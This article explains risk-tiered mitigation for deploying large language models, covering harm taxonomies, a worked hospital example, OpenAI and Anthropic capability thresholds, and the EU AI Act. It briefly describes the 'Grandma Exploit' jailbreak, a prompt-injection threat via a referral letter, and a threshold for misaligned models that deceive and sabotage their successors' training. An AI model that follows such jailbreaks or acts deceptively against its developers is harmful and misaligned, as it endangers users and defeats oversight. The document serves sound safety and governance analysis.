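# Risk-Tiered Mitigation in the Deployment of Large Language Models

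## What deploying a language model involves and what can go wrong

Risk-tiered mitigation means sorting large language models, or their uses, by how much harm they could do, and applying stronger protections where the expected harm is greater. Companies that train the models do this when deciding whether a new one is ready for public release. Hospitals, banks and public agencies also do it, often under other names, when deciding which tasks to use a model for.

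A large language model is a computer program that produces text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. It learns to do this from a very large body of text rather than from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies build one in stages. During pre-training, the program processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Even the company that built the model often cannot predict what it will be able to do, and has to test it to find out.

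A language model has to be built into a system before it becomes a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful text on its way in or out. Some systems, called agents, connect a model to tools such as a browser or a file store and work through tasks of many steps with little human supervision. If an agent goes wrong, it may send an email or delete a file before anyone checks what it is doing.

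Deployment means putting a system into real use. The developer trains a model and first makes it available. The deployer puts someone else's model to use, as a bank does when it builds a customer-service assistant on a model it has rented. One company can be both, but when they are separate, they know different things. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows its customers and what happens within its organisation when an answer is wrong.

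### Hosted and downloadable models

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software use the model. With a downloadable model, usually called open-weight, anyone can copy the weights and run them. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model for their own needs without giving them the weights, and some publish the training data and code along with the weights.

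Downloadable models let deployers keep sensitive records on their own machines, let researchers look for flaws without asking permission, and let people with little money adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. But developers have less control over a downloadable model than over a hosted one, where they can watch for abuse, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. They cannot make anyone install a fix for a downloadable model, and a determined user can retrain it until its protections are gone, where the developer cannot see it happen.

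The developer also cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Microsoft researchers released a downloadable model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already copied it and put it back online. One copy, Microsoft's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), is on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Such sites can remove a file, which stops casual users from getting it there, but they cannot delete copies on private disks.

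A hosted model can become unavailable in a single evening. Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable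 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The June episode shows that recall works, which is reassuring for anyone worried about a dangerous model. But businesses that had built on the two models lost access to them for more than two weeks, regardless of how they were using them. Recall also helps only as long as nobody publishes an equivalent model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best hosted ones.

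### Error, misuse and effects on society

Researchers have classified the harms of language models in many ways. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early catalogue from DeepMind, lists 21 risks in six areas, including bad medical advice, fraud and environmental damage. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two classes, risks inherent in the model and malicious use. Bengio and colleagues use three, which correspond roughly to error, misuse and effects on society. The three-class division is the most useful for choosing protections because it separates harms by whether anyone intended them and whether anyone could identify when they happened.

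Error covers unintended harm. The harm often comes from faulty output, such as invented facts, bad code or misleading advice, but accidents can also happen when a model works as designed. Wang and colleagues describe how Samsung employees used ChatGPT to check code and transcribe meetings, and so gave confidential source code and recordings to an outside company. A more accurate model would not have prevented this, but a rule about what staff may paste into ChatGPT might have.

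Misuse differs from error in that it is deliberate, and the people behind it adapt when developers fix a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with ties to governments already use general-purpose models in their operations. Developers train models to refuse such help, but users look for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past these protections. A well-known jailbreak, the "Grandma Exploit", used role-play involving a grandmother to obtain material that the model would normally withhold, such as how to make a bomb. Defences have improved since, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts.

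Effects on society come from many uses combined, each of which may be harmless. For example, early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. No single request to draft a brochure would cause such a decline, and no filter could catch it. Harm of this kind can also go uncounted, because a slow change in who gets hired hardly fits the usual idea of an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, property loss or a breach of rights. The report concludes that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done tangible damage, while effects on employment and education are still building up. It recommends prompt containment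 for fast-moving harms and long-term monitoring for slow ones.

Knowing where a harm comes from helps a developer choose a remedy, but more than one remedy may be possible. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that leaks private data. The leak originates in the training text, so the obvious remedy is to clean that text, but a developer can also change the training method or limit who may use the model and for what.

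### One hospital, two uses

Suppose a hospital wants a language model both to draft the letters patients take home at discharge and to suggest drug doses. The hospital and the figures below are invented, but the hospital's choice is an ordinary one.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, which here means a wrong statement in the model's output. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. To estimate it, the hospital has to trace where the wrong statement ends up. If the model produces 10,000 letters and 10,000 dose suggestions a year, and one in a hundred of each contains a serious mistake, there will be 100 letters and 100 dose suggestions with serious mistakes each year.

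| | Discharge letters | Dose suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by staff | 80, by the doctor who signs | 95, by a pharmacist |
| Reaching a patient | 20 | 5 |
| Typical result | a missed appointment, a confused phone call | too little of a needed drug, or a fatal overdose |

Dose suggestions have the better check, and a quarter as many mistakes get through, but they are still the much more dangerous use. Both columns describe the same model with the same error rate, so a single verdict on whether the model is "safe" would be of little use to the hospital.

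The pharmacist's check is a mitigation, which is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. If the software itself blocked every dose above a fixed maximum, that would also be a mitigation, and because it is built in, it would be called a safeguard. The risk that remains once mitigations are in place is the residual risk, which here is the five mistakes that still reach patients and whatever harm they cause. Residual risk can grow over time because people who work with a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it closely, which is known as automation bias. A pharmacist who caught 95 mistakes in the first year may catch 85 in the third, which would triple the number that reach patients even if the model had not changed.

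The two uses are also less separate than they appear in the table. A discharge letter usually lists the patient's medicines. If the model writes that list and gets a dose wrong, the family doctor may copy the error into the next prescription, and the low-risk use will have caused the kind of harm expected from the high-risk one. The hospital could let the model write the account of the illness but take the list of medicines directly from the prescribing record. Much of the work of sorting uses by risk is finding high-risk parts of low-risk tasks that can be handled separately.

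Harm can be deliberate as well as accidental. A threat model is an account of who might attack or abuse a system, and how. The hospital's might include an employee who asks for a neighbour's records, and an outsider who hides instructions in a referral letter that the model will read. The hospital can also run evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a system can do and where it fails. For example, it might test the system on a thousand past cases for which the right dose is known. It can also commission red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave.

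The developer will have done both already, and will usually have published a system card, which reports how it tested the system, what it found and which safeguards it added. The hospital should read the card but cannot rely on it alone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A developer's tests on general medical questions are little guide to how well the model will handle this hospital's abbreviations or serve its night staff.

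The hospital also has to choose between a hosted and a downloadable model. With a hosted model, patient records would leave the hospital, as Samsung's code left the company, unless the contract and set-up prevented it. With a downloaded model, the records would stay inside, but the hospital would have to install fixes itself. If a hosted model became unavailable for a fortnight, doctors could type the letters themselves, but staff may have lost practice in calculating doses, so the hospital would need to have a fallback and rehearse it.

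### From joint recommendations to restricted releases

Developers were weighing such questions before there was an agreed method. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. In June 2020 it began offering hosted access to its models, and after two years it concluded that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is a reason to monitor what users do rather than rely on foresight alone.

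In June 2022 three developers, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations based on their experience, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). Under the first of its three headings, "prohibit misuse", providers should publish rules of use and enforce them, for instance by limiting the rate of requests, filtering content, approving applications before they go live and monitoring for unusual activity. Under the second, on unintentional harm, they should evaluate their models properly, train them to behave more safely and document the remaining weaknesses, since prevention cannot always remove the danger entirely. Under the third, on working with other people, they should seek diverse views, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs decently.

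The recommendation already contains a basic form of risk tiers. Providers would name the domains in which use of a model needs extra scrutiny, and forbid some high-risk uses outright, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all issued statements of support. But the three companies that issued the recommendation called their principles preliminary, and the principles don't specify how capable a model must become before it needs stronger protection, or who would check that the protection is in place.

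Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both tied stronger protections to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model is considered to need them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. The promise was voluntary but had some effect. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In 2026, developers also restricted some of their most capable models to users they had vetted.

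## Risk tiers: sorting models by capability and uses by consequence

A capability threshold marks a single point at which a developer strengthens its protections, while risk tiers cover the whole range of harm, from uses that need hardly any precaution to systems that nobody should release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) defines a tier as a category of expected harm for which an organisation has chosen its mitigations beforehand. The June 2025 memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

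Choosing risk limits before a model is finished matters because an organisation that waits will have to choose them with a product ready to sell. Caputo and colleagues sketch a scheme of four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Some mitigations apply to every system in a tier, while others are used to move a system to a lower tier. If no mitigation can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

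### Likelihood, severity and room for error

The expected harm from an event is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often plot the two on a grid and mark which squares are acceptable. Caputo and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. In their example, a minor harm might be acceptable at a likelihood of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm at 1% but not 5%.

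The figures are only illustrative, but they imply a range for how much worse the serious harm is than the minor one. Suppose all four judgements apply the same limit on expected harm, L. If the minor harm has severity m and the serious harm has severity s, L must lie between 0.85m and 0.95m, and also between 0.01s and 0.05s. Both can be true only if the serious harm is more than 17 times and less than 95 times as bad as the minor one. That range is reasonable for two frauds, one costing the victim £100 and the other £5,000, but not for a confused phone call and a death. Nearly everyone would put that ratio far above 95, and a 1% chance of the death would then have to count as unacceptable too. Anyone who fills in such a grid is weighing one harm against another, and it is better to do so openly.

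Nobody can measure a model's risk exactly, so Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, which are margins below a threshold that allow for measurement error. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 70, and a model's score can vary by 8 points between runs. With an 8-point buffer, any model that scores 62 or more goes into the higher tier. If a better test varies by only 3 points, the buffer can shrink to 3. Caputo and colleagues also recommend wider buffers for higher tiers, and stronger evidence before anyone narrows them, because putting a model in too low a tier does more damage there. The drawback of buffers is that some models will carry restrictions they do not need, such as a model whose true score is 65 when the buffer is 8 points.

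This kind of buffer works well against random error but less well against systematic error. Testers may miss the prompt or tool that brings out a capability, and repeating the same test will not reveal that they missed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model's tier can also change over time, and Caputo and colleagues would repeat the classification at several points:

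- Before pre-training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and assigns a preliminary tier. Some protections, such as those against theft of the weights, have to start as soon as development does.
- During pre-training, tests at intervals show whether the forecast was too low.
- After pre-training, a fuller round of tests establishes what the basic model can do.
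- After post-training, developers test again to see whether the mitigations added there, such as refusals, were enough.
- After release, they reclassify the model if the world around it changes, for example because someone discovers a new jailbreak or a more skilled criminal group appears.

Better software around an old model can also make it more capable than it was at release. Retesting every old model whenever such software appears would be expensive, so the authors suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. They say, however, that researchers have not yet established whether similar models respond alike. Reclassification is also most useful for hosted models, since a developer cannot add protections to copies that people have already downloaded.

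### What a model can do

In practice, the large developers sort models mainly by ability, which they can test before anyone outside has used the model. Estimating expected harm requires assumptions about who will use the model and for what.

OpenAI tracks model abilities in three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

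| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
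| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, as well as security controls against theft. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. A model that reaches Critical needs protections while it is still under development. OpenAI had not specified those protections when it wrote the framework, and said it would halt further development until it had.

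To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A result below the warning score is usually enough to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold, but a higher one leads to debate. If the scores leave doubt, a committee of OpenAI's leaders can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The committee then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

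OpenAI tracks an ability in this way only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. That harm must be severe, must pose a danger that did not exist with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude most effects on society. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, for instance, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of abuse. Even a large fall in the hiring of young writers would not qualify if it happened slowly.

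Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

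For CB-1 models, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. For CB-2 models, it would apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detecting and responding to the most likely threats.

The threshold for misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, depends as much on use as on ability. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has broad access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. The company's main commitment here is to publish reports on what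 its systems can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

The threshold for automated research concerns fields in which very fast progress could disrupt international security. At present, Anthropic measures it only for AI research. A model would reach it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by contributing to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Because progress compounds, if better hardware and methods together are normally worth a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace would make the yearly increase 81-fold. Models at this threshold call for the most demanding measures in the policy, including research into defences against the best-funded attackers and comprehensive records of the company's own AI development.

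The two companies' thresholds are similar but don't always coincide. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. If AI research tripled its pace, it could meet Anthropic's threshold without showing that sign. So if one company's model has crossed a threshold and another's has not, the first model is not necessarily more dangerous.

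Anthropic's thresholds also fit the definition of a risk tier only loosely. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. It also no longer organises the policy around fixed safety levels. It separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

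### What a model is used for

A deployer such as a bank or a hospital needs to know which of its own tasks could hurt someone, and it usually gains little from knowing that a model is bad at designing weapons.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sorts AI systems by the risks of their use. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and, with a few exceptions, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. High-risk systems are the next tier. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes, including hiring, credit, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, and deployers have duties of their own. The main requirement for a third group, which includes chatbots and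 software that makes deepfakes, is to disclose that AI is involved. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties.

A system used for a listed high-risk purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The exemption might cover software that sorts benefit applications by language, but not software that scores the applicants. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products, so deployers should check which date is in force.

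A large language model has no single purpose, so lawmakers gave general-purpose models separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Caputo and colleagues note that its March 2025 draft called for risk tiers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the code.

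The number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's ability, but a regulator can check it easily, and a developer knows it before training starts. It is less reliable for models that specialise in biology, which may be dangerous at a smaller size, and for models that gain much of their ability from longer reasoning after training. The EU sorts models roughly by ability and systems by use. When a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on a large model, both sets of rules can apply, with duties falling on different organisations.

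The Act leaves a public agency with a good deal of sorting still to do. Two questions are useful. The first is what is at stake in the sector, since a mistake in policing or social security usually matters more than one in parks and gardens. The other is whether the agency can reverse an error before it does lasting damage. An invented city government might sort four uses like this:

| Use | If the model is wrong | Can the city reverse it? | Tier |
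|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising residents' replies about a new cycle lane | Officials overlook an objection | Yes, the replies are on file | Low |
| Answering questions about benefit deadlines | Someone applies too late | Only if the city finds out | Middle |
| Recommending that a benefit should stop | A family cannot pay its rent | It can repay the money, but the family may have lost its home | High |
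| Ranking emergency calls | An ambulance arrives too late | No | Highest |

Neither the sector nor the Act's levels would be enough to produce this table. Answering a question about deadlines and stopping a benefit both belong to social security, but a family feels the effects of a wrongly stopped benefit much sooner and may never recover from them. Under the Act, a chatbot that only answers questions about deadlines would probably have to do little more than tell people they are talking to a machine, although a wrong answer could cost somebody a month's income.

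To turn these categories into risk tiers, the city would have to assign mitigations to each one in advance. Occasional spot checks might be enough for the summaries. For the chatbot, the city could record every answer and promise to honour any deadline that the chatbot gets wrong. That promise would make the chatbot's errors reversible, though no less frequent, and so might justify moving it to the low tier. For benefits, an official could make each decision, and payments could continue until any appeal was over. The city might let the model transcribe emergency calls but not rank them.

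Reversibility also depends on how many people an error affects. A clerk can correct one wrong deadline in an afternoon, but if the chatbot gives the same wrong date to ten thousand people, the city may not be able to reach them all in time. An agency should therefore reassess a use's tier whenever the use grows, even if the task and the model stay the same.

### How much harm to expect

An estimate of expected harm covers both what a model can do and how people use it, while sorting by either one alone leaves out much or all of the other. Caputo and colleagues prefer this estimate wherever the data allow. Where the data are too poor, they recommend scenarios. A developer would describe a harmful outcome in detail, then treat its full occurrence as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. Caputo and colleagues would sort by ability alone only where scenarios fail too, though the large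 developers have mostly started there.

A deployer can sort uses into tiers with rough numbers. In the hospital described earlier, 20 faulty letters and 5 faulty dose suggestions reached patients each year. The dose suggestions do more expected harm if the average dose error is more than four times as bad as the average letter error. Doctors might argue about whether it is 50 or 500 times as bad, but they would all put dose suggestions in the higher tier.

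Rare catastrophes are harder to assign to a tier. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a model-assisted biological attack between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the deaths from it between a thousand and a million. Expected deaths would then range from 0.1 to 10,000 a year, which could cover every tier in a scheme. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates will have unacceptably large error bars, and that harm to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify.

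They think cybersecurity is the best place to begin because the many attacks companies already report provide a baseline. They also expect AI to break into weakly defended systems before well-defended ones, so that small harms give warning of large ones. This warning is useful only if abilities grow gradually, since a model that improved suddenly could cause large harms without causing small ones first.

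OpenAI's newer framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, shows how hard it is to get from ability to expected harm. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is dozens of times lower in lives, and more than a hundred times lower in money, than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Yet the abilities that place a model in Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and biological weapons are nearly the same, often word for word, as those for High and Critical in the older framework. If the tiers measured expected harm, such a large change in the threshold should have moved them. They still measure ability, although OpenAI also considers the likelihood and scale of harm when it decides whether to accept the residual risk. The new framework also names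 harmful manipulation as a risk, which the older one left out, but does not yet set any tiers for it.

### A model that is strong in only one dangerous step

Models are often excellent at one task and poor at another, which Caputo and colleagues call a "jagged" capability profile. This matters for biological weapons because an attacker has to succeed at a series of steps. OpenAI tests five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. If a model scored 90% on tests of one stage and 30% on each of the others, its 42% average might make it look harmless.

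Whether a model that helps with only one step is harmless depends on who uses it. A novice with a 30% chance of succeeding at each of five independent steps has about a 0.24% chance of completing all five. If a model raises one step to 90%, that chance rises to about 0.73%. A skilled team with a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 30% chance at the fifth has about a 20% chance of completing all five, which rises to about 59% if the model raises the fifth step to 90%. The model triples the chance of success in both cases, but it adds about half a percentage point for the novice and 39 points for the team.

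These figures support having separate thresholds for different users, as both companies do. A model needs broad ability to make a novice dangerous, but it may need only the one skill that a skilled team lacks to make that team dangerous. This is why Anthropic defines CB-2 by whether a model can replace a rare expert. The number of people who try also matters, because novices would account for more of the added harm if they made more than 81 attempts for every attempt by a skilled team. Developers cannot learn from their own tests how many people would try, so Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments, which are better placed to study hostile groups, supply that part of the estimate.

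Tiers based on average scores would handle this case badly. It would be safer to classify a model by its strongest dangerous skill and then ask who already has the other skills needed. This would sometimes place a model in too high a tier, but its weaknesses may not hold an attacker back for long, since the attacker can use a second model or a specialised tool for those steps.

### One model in two uses

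Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do useful work in those fields. The two belong in the same tier by capability, but they may belong in different tiers by expected harm because their users and safeguards differ.

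The right tier depends on the harm that the developer is trying to prevent. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without Anthropic's filters or list of approved customers, whichever products the model was used in, so protection against theft has to match what the model can do. Protection against misuse by customers can differ between products, because the developer controls who uses each product and what it will answer.

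The same model might also work inside Anthropic, writing the code that trains its successor. It could then reach the threshold for misaligned systems without gaining any new ability, because people rely on it and have given it more access. OpenAI likewise reassesses a model when its deployment conditions change significantly, for example when the company lets customers retrain it or releases the weights.

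Deployers face a version of this problem when employees find new uses for a product. Suppose a benefits office buys a general assistant for drafting letters, and an official begins asking it which claimants should lose their payments. The use has moved from the low tier to the high one, even though the model is the same. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can take on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a deployer. The office would do better to record a tier for each use rather than each product, and to require approval before a use moves to a higher tier.

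### A threshold that nobody can show has been crossed

Many thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help, which can be tested directly by watching people try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a test in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with help from language models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

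About 5.2% of the group with language models (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group (five people), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, so many novices could manage a single step even though hardly any completed the whole set.

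The result is good evidence that models of mid-2025 had not turned novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant, which means the trial could have missed a doubling in successes. The results also did not appear until February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Trials like this are the best available check on whether test scores translate into practical ability, but they are too slow to use in deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

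Anthropic has had to make that decision repeatedly without such evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, its biology threshold for known weapons, as it had done with Opus 5 in July. In November it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. These judgements are compatible, because helping a novice follow a known method requires less capability than replacing a leading specialist. The trial does not refute the CB-1 judgements, since it tested much older models.

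The CB-2 judgement has become less certain. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

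Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence more than the conclusion. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the judgement depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers found dated from May, three months before the model's release. They call for new tests and for independent ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but doubts that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

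When the evidence is unclear, a model's tier depends on whether the developer requires proof that the model is dangerous or proof that it is safe. Anthropic left its models below CB-2 while admitting doubt. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The practical difference may be smaller than it seems, since Anthropic already applies its CB-1 protections to these models, and crossing CB-2 would mainly extend protections of similar strength to more uses. Still, a developer that waits for proof of danger will tend to add protections too late, while acting on every doubt will restrict some models that were never dangerous.

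OpenAI had to apply its rule in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, an unreleased model, did so well over a few days of early tests that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's actions as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

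The episode also exposed a gap in the Critical tier. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI specified protections for Critical models, but the company was still defining many of its new security requirements when the model arrived. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the stricter controls, while much of the rest stayed paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

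## The risk frontier: where using a language model stops being worth its risk

Risk tiers rank uses by the harm they could do, but an organisation deciding whether to use a model also needs to know what it would gain. The risk frontier separates tasks where a model's benefit outweighs its added risk from those where it does not.

Suppose the model in the hospital example saves a doctor ten minutes on each letter but only one minute on each dose. Over 10,000 of each, the hospital gains about 1,670 hours from the letters and 170 from the doses. Since 20 faulty letters and 5 faulty doses reach patients, it gains about 83 hours for every faulty letter and 33 for every faulty dose. Many hospitals would accept a confused phone call in return for 83 hours of doctors' time, so the letters are inside the frontier. The doses are outside it because few hospitals would accept a possible overdose in return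 for 33 hours.

The frontier depends on how much risk the model adds, because doctors also make mistakes without it. If doctors working alone let seven equally serious dose errors through each year, using the model would prevent two of them, and its dose suggestions would be worth having even if they saved no time. A hospital that does not know how many errors its doctors make without the model cannot tell whether using it is worth the risk.

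Intuition is a poor guide to where the frontier lies because models' abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

### The safety–usefulness frontier of one system

The safety–usefulness frontier concerns a single system and the different ways of setting it up. Each setting, such as a stricter filter or a different underlying model, gives some level of safety and some level of usefulness. A setting is on the frontier if no other available setting is both safer and more useful. (A setting that ties on one measure and wins on the other also counts as better.)

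For an organisation that is building an agent, the choice of model is one such setting. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran 28 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and had another model score each attempt from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety. If the organisation could choose from only five of them, its options would look like this:

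| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (compressed) | 2.81 | 1.73 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 | 2.51 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.62 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.49 | 2.40 | No, GPT-5.1 is better on both |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.46 | 1.90 | No, GPT-5 is better on both |

Switching from Qwen to GPT-5 moves the agent along the frontier, gaining 0.89 points of safety and losing 0.32 points of helpfulness. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the agent's work. Choosing GPT-5.2 over GPT-5.1 would be a mistake on these two measures whatever the work. Pushing the frontier outward means adding a setting that the old ones cannot match. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than GPT-4.1 mini, the safest model in the comparison from outside the GPT-5 family. The scores are only as reliable as the model that assigned them, a version of Qwen 3 32B, which was also the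 model that scored highest for helpfulness.

A developer who tries to make a model both safer and more helpful may only trade one for the other. Plaut trained four small downloadable models for safety, for helpfulness, for each in turn and for both at once. Gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. When a user asked one of these models to raise a patient's dose of metformin without saying by how much, it guessed 1,500 mg, which scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. An agent that looks up what it needs and then acts safely typically scores 3 on both. The training data included examples that did well on both measures, but none of the trained models learned to do the same. Plaut leaves open whether the cause was the training method, too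 little data or a real conflict between the two aims.

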